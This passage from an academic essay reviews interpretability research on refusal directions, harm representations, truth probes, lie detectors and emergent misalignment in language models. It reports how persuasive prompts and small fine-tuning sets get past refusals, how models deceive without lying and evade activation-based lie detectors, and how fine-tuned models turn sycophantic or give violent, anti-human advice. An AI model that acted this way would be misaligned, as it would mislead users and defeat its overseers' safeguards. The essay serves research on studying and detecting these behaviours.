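A toy example shows how directions can differ this much and still have the same effect on refusal. Suppose an activation holds three numbers: how strongly the model tends to refuse, how much its wording appeals to safety, and how much its wording appeals to the limits of its abilities. One refusal direction is (1, 1, 0) and another is (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues typically found. If the chance of refusing depends only on the first number, adding either direction raises it by the same amount. A researcher would need to measure both the refusal rate and the angle between the directions to see that they differ but have the same effect on refusal.

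Joad and colleagues found something similar with sparse autoencoders. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. Many features ranked high for all 11 sets. Others ranked high for only one or a few, with labels such as "crime how-to requests" or "exact future predictions". A direction built from ten features per set was enough to produce refusals, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. On this account, each refusal direction combines a shared core with additions for a particular subject or style.

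Steering adds the core and the additions together. The core determines how often the model refuses, while the additions affect the reason it gives. The refusal rate is a single number, so researchers cannot tell from it that the network has several grounds for refusing. This matters for the question of norms because a standard for declining requests would have to distinguish between those grounds. An office might reject one form because it is fraudulent and another because a page is missing, but only the second applicant can fix the problem by sending the page. Researchers who looked only at steering would miss any such distinctions the model makes.

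The size of the shared core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that 882 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 sets at the last of the three layers they examined. But their comparison of pairs of sets at that layer shows two with only 731 features in common, so the core shared by all 11 cannot be larger than 731. Some of the overlap also comes from the method. Nearly all the comparisons used the same harmless requests, and since most features are inactive at any one token, a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely separate the two groups.

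The labels need similar caution. GPT-4 wrote them from the examples that activated each feature most, and it labelled the same feature differently depending on which set the examples came from. It labelled one feature as being about missing inputs when the examples came from all the sets together, but about malware and publishing people's private details when they came from requests for help with crimes. The feature might play several roles, or the labels might describe the examples more than the feature.

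The toy example also helps to explain an earlier result. Any mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) that uses no negative amounts will also have a positive first number, and will therefore also raise the chance of refusal. Together these mixtures form a cone. With more basic directions b₁ to bₙ, it contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such cones by optimisation instead of comparing averages, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones with several dimensions in which every direction influences refusal.

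Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether some refusal directions work independently of one another. Directions at right angles can still interact, because the later layers of a network are not linear, and removing one direction early on can change how strongly another appears later. The researchers therefore required that intervening on either direction leave the other unchanged, and they still found several that affected refusal. This suggests more than one mechanism, which is compatible with a single control for refusal if several mechanisms feed into the same decision.

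They also found that the direction obtained by comparing averages represented more than refusal. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The 2024 result therefore shows that one direction can change whether a model refuses, but not that refusal has only one direction or that this direction represents nothing else.

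### Separating harm from refusal

Joad and colleagues based their feature analysis on activations from the token just before the reply, when the network has processed the whole request. A judgement about the request might have formed earlier. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for an earlier judgement in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

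When someone sends a request to a chat model, the software adds a few fixed markers after it to show that the assistant's reply comes next. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last marker. Both positions have access to the whole request. Earlier studies had mostly used the last marker. The models refused less reliably when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers and that activations at the end of the request might represent something other than refusal.

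To find out, the team averaged the activations of two groups in which the models had behaved as intended, harmful requests that they refused and harmless ones that they answered. They then gave any further activation h a score:

s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

If the two similarities are 0.7 and 0.4, for example, the score is 0.3, and the activation is closer to the refused harmful group. For ordinary requests this cannot separate harm from refusal, because the two go together. The informative cases are those in which the model behaved wrongly. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money" and how to sever one's employment with a company. Other requests were harmful, but the models answered them anyway. On average, these misjudged cases were closest to the following groups:

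| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and mainly by how the model was going to respond at the last marker. In Llama 2, the grouping by response appeared only in the later layers. The researchers also tested the tokens just before the end of the request and the markers between the request and the last marker, but the last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of misjudged case grouped by harm in all three models.

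So a network can represent a question about financial options as harmless and still refuse it. Zhao and colleagues describe the score at the end of the request, averaged over layers, as the model's belief about harmfulness. "Harm score" is a safer name, because finding that requests group by harmfulness does not by itself show that the model uses that grouping.

### The reply-inversion experiment

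To test whether the models use these directions, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker, then steered the models along each. Both directions made the models refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them when steered along the harmfulness direction and 100% when steered along the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. The two directions were not very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

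Both directions can lead to refusal, so refusals alone cannot show what either one represents. The researchers therefore designed a task in which the model needs different words to report harm and to refuse. After a request such as "how to kill the lights in my room", they asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is the right answer about the lights, and it is also the kind of word a model uses to refuse.

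The two directions now had opposite effects on the answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests tended to change "No" to "Certainly", as if the network now represented those requests as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally kept the answer at "No". For harmful requests, where "Certainly" is correct, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. If the refusal direction had represented harm, it would have changed the answers in the same way as the harmfulness direction.

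This is the best evidence so far that the two are separate, but the comparison is not quite even. The team applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to all the tokens, including the markers, so the interventions differed in position as well as direction. Applying the refusal direction to the request alone had almost no effect on the answer. That fits their claim that the refusal direction does not carry the judgement about harm, although it may simply have little effect of any kind at that position. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because the smaller models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

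Zhao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger models. A later paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B, which is about twice the size of theirs. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed only 33% of the replies, but this shows that the effect exists in at least one larger model.

### A switch and a judgement

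These experiments support treating refusal and harmfulness as different kinds of feature. The refusal feature seems to control whether the model declines. Turning it up makes the model decline almost anything, including a question about yoga, and the reason the model gives can vary with the direction the researcher uses. The harmfulness feature seems more like a judgement, because it depends on what the user asked and can be right or wrong. The network can also use it for something other than refusing, such as answering a question about harm. On this view, the model probably declined the yoga question because its refusal feature was turned up, then made up a reason, although nobody has run the inversion task on that example.

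The distinction also makes it clearer how safeguards fail. Zhao and colleagues studied prompts written to get round refusals and found signs of both mistakes about a case and breaches of a norm. Some persuasive prompts lowered the harm score until the network represented the request as harmless. Other kinds of prompt sometimes left the harm score high but suppressed the refusal signals, so the model complied with a request it still represented as harmful.

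The researchers then trained models further (fine-tuned them) on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with harmful requests outside these examples, yet their harm scores for these new requests barely changed. In terms of the imaginary models, h barely changed while w, its influence on refusal, weakened.

Both the judgement that a request is harmful and the refusal direction survived fine-tuning. When the team recomputed the refusal direction after fine-tuning and added it to harmless requests, the models still refused, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. Fine-tuning had changed when the refusal direction became active. This leaves open whether a norm that training can disconnect so easily was ever more than a habit.

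### Testing the two features

The harmfulness direction does well on the test of information. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests lay about five standard deviations apart along this direction, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.16, so the two were again close to a right angle. The refusal direction mainly carries information about what the model is about to do. A norm against harm needs information about the request, so a feature that only predicts the reply is not enough.

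However, the two positions do not separate this information cleanly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a probe that identified ten categories of harm from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly information about refusal. Its average AUROC was 0.937. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen request from a category above one from outside it, and guessing would give 0.5. Information about harm is therefore still present at that position, even if requests there do not group mainly by harm. But the probe already reached 0.903 at the network's first block, where so little processing has happened that much of the result may come from individual words.

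The refusal direction plainly passes the test of use. The inversion task shows that networks can use the harmfulness feature to answer questions about harm, but it is less clear that refusal usually depends on that feature. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examined this in four models. Interventions showed that refusal depended on harm in OLMo, and refusal correlated with harm in GPT-OSS. In a third model, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, and the fourth could not be placed in either group. A model like the third might still be applying a standard when it refuses, but probing only for harm would test for the wrong standard.

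*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives further reason for doubt. It studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many sub-networks, in English and several Indian languages. The model's middle layers weakly separated harmful from harmless requests. The change that accompanied refusal came mostly in the late layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout (the absolute cosine never exceeded 0.10). When the researchers added the harm direction once in a middle layer, its effect faded before the output. This would explain why a model can detect harm about equally well across languages but refuse unevenly. The link from judgement to action may therefore be the weakest part of the mechanism.

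The persuasive prompts are the clearest evidence that the harmfulness feature can be in error, because they were harmful and the feature represented some of them as harmless. The refusal switch cannot misrepresent a request in this way, since it only turns a refusal on or off. It can come on at the wrong time, but some other standard is needed to judge that.

The harm score might supply that standard. When Llama 3 refused the question about strangling options, its activations at the end of the request grouped with those of harmless requests, so one could call the refusal a mistake by the model's own standard. This comes closer than anything else in these experiments to the reference point that critics say is missing. But it assumes that the harm score is the standard and the refusal deviates from it. One could equally say that the model follows a policy of refusing violent-sounding requests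 and that its harm score does not affect these refusals. As with the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, the activations alone do not determine which description is right. Evidence that the model corrects such refusals itself would favour describing them as mistakes.

The two features differ most in how general they are. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions separately for several categories of risk. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for the other categories, while the average for the harmfulness direction was only 0.6. The refusal result agrees with the findings of Joad and colleagues, whose refusal directions were very similar for hate speech and crime and differed most when the reason for refusing was not harm.

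Interventions confirmed that the difference matters. The researchers asked the model whether requests about hate and violence could cause harm, while subtracting the harmfulness direction of one category at a time. Subtracting the direction for the requests' own category or for adult content changed every answer to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning produced "No" only 32% of the time, and subtracting the average direction over all the categories did so 52% of the time.

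Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of fine-grained understanding. It could also mean that the network has a collection of topic detectors and no general concept of harm. A similarity of 0.6 fits something in between, where the categories share a component but each also has a large component of its own. People's judgements of harm may have a similar structure, since slander and poisoning have little in common except that someone is worse off. The feature's generality depends on whether it carries over to unfamiliar kinds of harm, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

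The researchers built a detector from the harm scores of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2's refusals, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. The detector did much worse on unfamiliar material, catching only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category, in a set that OpenAI had collected to test content moderation. Many of the texts in that set were statements rather than requests. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, about 50 in one case, raised the detection rate to between 83% and 95%. The network therefore held the information needed to recognise these harms, but the original direction did not capture it. This is a weakness in one way of reading the network, but also evidence against a single harmfulness direction that covers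 every case.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, could read harmfulness from activations in most of the 18 languages they tested, but their probes performed close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that refusal depends partly on how a user phrases a request, based on tests of five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. Wording mattered least in the largest model on one set of harmful requests, but on another set it did not matter less in larger models, so it is unclear whether larger models will come to refuse on the basis of harm alone.

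## Truthfulness as an internal standard

Truth is a better test case than harm, because using a harm score as a standard requires deciding which requests are harmful, and people disagree about that. To assert something is to present it as true, so the assertion that Riga is in Estonia is incorrect however often people make it, and anyone can check it on a map. Some philosophers hold that a speaker should also know what she asserts, but few would call a false assertion correct. Researchers can therefore check a model's internal states against facts that don't depend on the model, its raters or its developers.

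Still, a liar can represent a statement as true without treating its truth as a reason to assert it. The same could hold for a model, since true beliefs would help it to deceive as well as to tell the truth (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, without labelled examples. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. Training pushes the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two towards a sum of 1, and discourages it from assigning one half to each. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on activations for labelled statements about five topics and tested them on a sixth. Marks and Tegmark argued that activations for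 true and false statements differ along one direction, and that moving activations along it changes whether a model labels a statement true.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on other topics correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 40.8% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been more accurate. This suggests that the probe often gave a negated statement the same label as the original, perhaps because it responded to the familiar pairing of "earth" and "sun". Log probability makes similar errors on negated statements.

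Levinstein and Herrmann next trained on all the affirmative statements, including those whose negations they were about to test, and on 550 negated statements about companies. With this additional data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only a little, to between 52.6% and 60.1%, depending on the layer.

They also doubt that labelled examples alone can single out truth. Researchers have to use statements whose truth is settled, and among these the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. Burns and colleagues' method, which looks for consistency instead of using labels, has the same difficulty, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

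In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied that language models represent truth in two dimensions. The direction that separates true from false affirmative statements differs from the one that also works for negated statements. A classifier that accounted for this difference correctly labelled 94% of simple statements.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these difficulties by setting out what a representation would need to be like to count as a belief. They list four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

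- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly right on matters about which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it is consistent across logically related and reworded statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject. If the direction for truth were reversed between cities and numbers, they would have to know the subject before they could interpret a score.
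- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output.

Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's criteria of information and use. Herrmann and Levinstein consider her third criterion, misrepresentation, redundant here, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart on her list. Uniformity is close to the test of generality. Coherence concerns how representations relate to one another, so it covers a small part of organisation.

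They defend uniformity on practical grounds. If a network tracked truth differently for every topic, it would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use what works on one topic to find out what it believes about a new one. The same reasoning applies to a reference point for alignment, because people cannot judge an unfamiliar case by a standard they cannot locate. Requiring accuracy also has a practical drawback. It limits testing to settled questions, which excludes claims like "humans have free will" and most of the questions people would want to ask about a model's beliefs.

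### How far truth directions carry over

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* asked whether problems with negation came from the probes or the models. For each of eight Llama models, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. In the two Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in the 13-billion-weight models and in Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The researchers concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could succeed by doing only slightly better than guessing.

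A control experiment supports the claim that the structure comes from training. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, probes for statements about animals reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58. With the trained weights, all four kinds of probe reached 1.0.

Probes trained on simple statements also did better than chance on sentences joined by "and" or "or", on exam and trivia questions, and on summaries of articles. In the trivia experiment, 55.3% of the model's answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. Out of every 100 answers, it accepted about 51 of the 55 correct ones and 29 of the 45 wrong ones.

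All of these results concern whether a probe trained on one kind of material works on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a new probe for each kind of material instead, to see whether true and false statements remain separable at all. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model by its perplexity:

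PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

where u₁ to u_N are the statement's tokens. This is the pre-training penalty averaged over the tokens and put through an exponential. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for simple statements in their original form. Separability fell as perplexity rose in all four model families and on all four datasets. It fell about as fast for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct benchmark answer does not indicate a robust representation. Some loss is reasonable, because a typo in an unusual name can leave any reader unsure which city a sentence is about. Perplexity does not fully explain the loss, since translation reduced separability without measurably raising perplexity.

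Negation barely hurt the performance of the neural-network probes in this experiment. Haller and colleagues infer that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes caused the failure on negated statements, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes it to the models. Both explanations could be partly right. If a model separates true from false along one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, a newly trained probe will work on negated statements even though an old one fails.

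The studies are harder to reconcile on the effect of model size. When Haller and colleagues used a neural-network probe, the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, lost separability fastest. When they asked the models directly whether each statement was true, larger models were slightly more robust. Truth directions therefore pass the test of information for plainly worded, familiar facts, but larger models do not clearly do better on unfamiliar wording.

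### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truthful speaker also has to recognise when she has no grounds for an answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that probes with only two labels cannot represent this lack of grounds. Let φ be a statement and K what a model has learned. On their definition, the model treats φ as true if P(φ | K) reaches some threshold and as false if P(not φ | K) reaches another. If neither probability reaches its threshold, the model treats φ as neither true nor false.

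They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They also invented names to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A two-label probe could handle these by giving them middling scores, so they let each probe assign no label when its score was inconclusive. The probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, which suggests that the probes were measuring something other than the model's support for the statement.

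The researchers' own probe has a separate direction for each of the three labels. It uses every token in a sentence because "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the country appears. It outperformed the other probes and generalized better to the other datasets. The true and false directions were much less opposed than they would be if falsehood were simply the reverse of truth, which would give a cosine similarity of −1.

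The probe for the third direction might be detecting strange names instead of missing knowledge, because all the unlearnable statements contained made-up words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using facts that became known only after a model's training. If the direction also responds to those facts, that would be evidence that the model represents the difference between judging a statement false and having no view on it.

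### A spectrum of truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some studies find a general truth direction and others do not. They tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional (the number of sides of a triangle), empirical (the boiling point of water), logical (what follows by inference), fictional (what holds within a story, such as Frodo carrying the Ring), and ethical (whether an action is wrong). Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

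They also built two sets of responses that they counted as lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who gave a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the matching honest cases, the same expert gave the answer the model had originally chosen. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot separate the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement.

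For the other set, which the researchers call expectation-inverted, they told the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on both sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the material together did well on everything. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of material may fail to find the general one.

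A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose an activation holds three numbers. The first is high for every honest answer, the second only for true statements of fact, and the third only for honest answers to a supposed expert. A probe trained on facts might rely mostly on the second number and fail on answers to the expert, although the first number would have worked for both. Training on both kinds of material would make the probe more likely to use the first number. But a probe could also succeed on both by adding the second and third numbers, even if the first did not exist. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones in this way.

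To look for both kinds of direction, they trained a probe on all the material, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain. After removing several shared directions, they still found directions that worked well for one domain but performed close to chance on the others.

They then compared the probes' directions. For this they used a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to dimensions along which the test activations vary:

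cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, with no covariance between them, the adjusted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second dimension, which hardly varies, so they rank most statements in much the same order.

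Adjusted similarity predicted how well a probe would carry over from one dataset to another with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This result corrects earlier work that took low cosine similarity as a sign of separate truth directions. It is weaker evidence of why probes carry over, because adjusted similarity is mathematically the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too.

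The hypothesis can explain much of the earlier disagreement. Probes generalize widely in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* because questions and statements of fact share directions, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have found a narrow direction that did not extend to negation. The hypothesis doesn't explain why separability falls when Haller and colleagues train a new probe on misspelled statements, since that involves no transfer. It is compatible with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third direction but does not predict it.

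The expectation-inverted result can also be read in more than one way. Because the researchers had reversed the labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should have ranked these statements backwards and scored near 0. A score near 0.5 means that the probe tracked neither literal truth nor honesty as they defined it. One might also deny that a model asked to play a dishonest person lies in either case, since truth can count for or against a reply, depending on context. Truth directions generalise across ordinary subject matter, but so far not across social situations in which someone might have a motive to say something false.

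### Ethical statements

Probes carry over between ethics and the other kinds of truth, which seems to support the view that models contain implicit norms. If a model represents "lying to a jury is wrong" in the same way as "Paris is the capital of France", it might seem to contain moral truths.

In the experiment's ethical items, a user described an action and the assistant replied either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The researchers used 4,000 short examples from the existing ETHICS dataset, whose labels record what people generally recognise as right or wrong. A successful probe therefore shows only that the model's activations distinguish verdicts that fit common moral opinion from those that don't, partly along the same directions that distinguish true from false factual statements.

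The finding is still significant because the network doesn't seem to store moral verdicts in a separate format, and it represents them as things one can get right or wrong. But the shared direction might track what people widely accept, which would explain why it covers claims about both Paris and perjury. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that truth probes probably capture an overlap between truth and accepted belief. For geography, researchers could separate the two by testing popular misconceptions. There is no agreed way to do this for ethics, because anyone who claims that common moral opinion is mistaken has to argue for it from other moral views. The result could therefore hold even if there are no moral truths, and it does not answer Spizzirri's objection that facts about what people accept cannot establish what they ought to do.

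### What post-training changes

Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. They trained probes on the four kinds of truth other than ethics and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 for their respective chat versions. The adjusted similarity between the truth and sycophancy directions also fell. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only with stronger regularisation, which penalises large probe weights more heavily, so the effect depends partly on the method.

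If the finding holds, post-training changes how a model represents truth as well as adding rules of conduct. Base models represent giving in to an expert as somewhat similar to stating a falsehood, and post-training weakens that similarity. Developers intend post-training to make assistants more honest, yet it may have led models to represent one kind of dishonesty as less like falsehood. This complicates the view that training has already supplied a standard of truthfulness, because the standard would differ before and after post-training.

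The researchers suggest that this may explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but they did not test that by restoring the earlier geometry and checking whether flattery declined. Alternatively, chat models may give more weight to what users tell them. A physics professor's answer is evidence about a physics question, so a model that changes its answer in response is not lying, and a truth probe would be right not to flag it. However, when Ying and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had originally answered correctly, the probes generalized just as poorly. The probe trained on all the material could also separate agreement with a wrong expert from agreement with a right one, so the activations still carry some information about the difference.

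### Truth as a reason for an answer

For truth to guide a model's assertions, the truth directions would have to influence what it says. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this by steering the models just before they completed a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in". They compared the change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length, which rules out directions that merely disturb every word. Relative to the unexplained variation in the results, their own truth direction had an effect of 0.439, compared with 0.411 for the two-dimensional method from *Truth is Universal* and 0.155 for the difference of means. The direction from *Truth is Universal* carried over poorly to other datasets, so a direction can affect answers in one area without representing truth in general.

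Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions, comparing the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions for particular domains raised the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered this figure by 0.07. The effects were small and mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. The researchers think the general direction did harm because it combines factual truth with variation due to sycophancy. On this evidence, directions for factual truth pass the test of use, at least weakly, but the general direction does not.

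Steering on factual questions can't show whether a model would keep to the truth when it has a reason to say something else, but its behaviour gives some indication. In the experiment with supposed experts, Llama 70B changed its answer to match theirs only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was more confident. Something in the model usually outweighs the pressure to agree, though nobody has shown that a truth direction is responsible.

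Truthfulness also requires more than avoiding false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Mr Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but falsely implied that he had never had one himself. Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B 67 times.

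Berger then applied truth probes trained on plain statements. The probes flagged 83.5% of the lies in each model, but only 47.4% of the misleading answers in Gemma and 53.6% in Llama. Training the probes on short dialogues raised the rates for misleading answers to 63.9% and 74.2%. This improvement may come from detecting poor answers rather than deception, because a misleading reply usually also answers the question badly. A model could perfectly follow a norm against stating falsehoods and still mislead people, so a falsity detector covers only part of what people mean by honesty.

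### Mistakes and lies

A model can say something false because it represents the matter wrongly or because it says the opposite of what it represents. To tell these apart, researchers must establish what the model believes separately from what is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) therefore defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers asked each question five times and kept only those the assistant answered correctly. If the model later contradicted that answer while playing a character, they counted it as a lie.

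A model can therefore depart from a standard of its own in a definite sense, as the test of possible error requires. This doesn't fully settle which of the two answers expresses the model's own view, because the helpful assistant is also a character that post-training produced. It also doesn't cover cases in which the model's belief is false.

Those cases are difficult for probes because researchers train probes on labels based on facts about the world. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. If a probe classifies it as true, researchers cannot tell from that output alone whether the model has a false belief about Bissau, the model has no belief about it, or the probe misread the activation.

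Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, addressed part of this problem by training 13 models to lie and verifying from their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney also tested four lie detectors on 31 other models, with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, that lied because a prompt told them to. All four worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Training a model to lie may change how it represents truth, or the activation-based detectors may have relied all along on something that usually accompanies a lie.

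## Stable characters and personality features

A character trait affects many kinds of behaviour, whereas a refusal feature governs one kind of act and a truth direction concerns one property of statements. Someone who learns that a nurse hid a dosing error will also expect her to keep careless records and blame her colleagues, although these acts have little in common except the kind of person who does them. Systems of norms also connect unlike acts. A duty of honesty, for example, applies to records, excuses and tax returns. Persona features are directions that track and influence a character trait across many unrelated contexts, so they are the defenders' strongest candidate for an organised standard inside a model.

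### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence for such features is what Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment, the spread of misconduct from a narrow set of training examples to unrelated areas. Beckmann and Butlin recount in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that Betley was fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another experiment when he happened to ask it about its alignment, and its answer was that it was misaligned. For the resulting paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, its answers included anti-human views, recommendations of violence and deceptive advice.

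In the usual test, researchers ask a model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) follows this method and counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, with the coherence threshold excluding gibberish.

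As a control, Betley and colleagues ran the same training with secure code. Beckmann and Butlin put the rate of misaligned answers at 50% after insecure code and 0% after secure code, so neither further training nor programming examples alone can explain the change. Vetter and colleagues found lower rates in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35% of the time. After training on good advice from the same field, the rate never exceeded 0.42% (one answer in 240).

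The effect is widespread but not universal. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a repeat of the comparison in four model families, the largest with 397 billion weights, using Betley and colleagues' code and questions. Alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports another replication, on GPT-4o, in which misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general benchmark and 23.1 on a test of deception. It also cites an earlier experiment in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3 32B.

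Training on wrong answers in other fields can cause the same broad misalignment as training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on the wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the cause can't simply be the loss of trained refusals.

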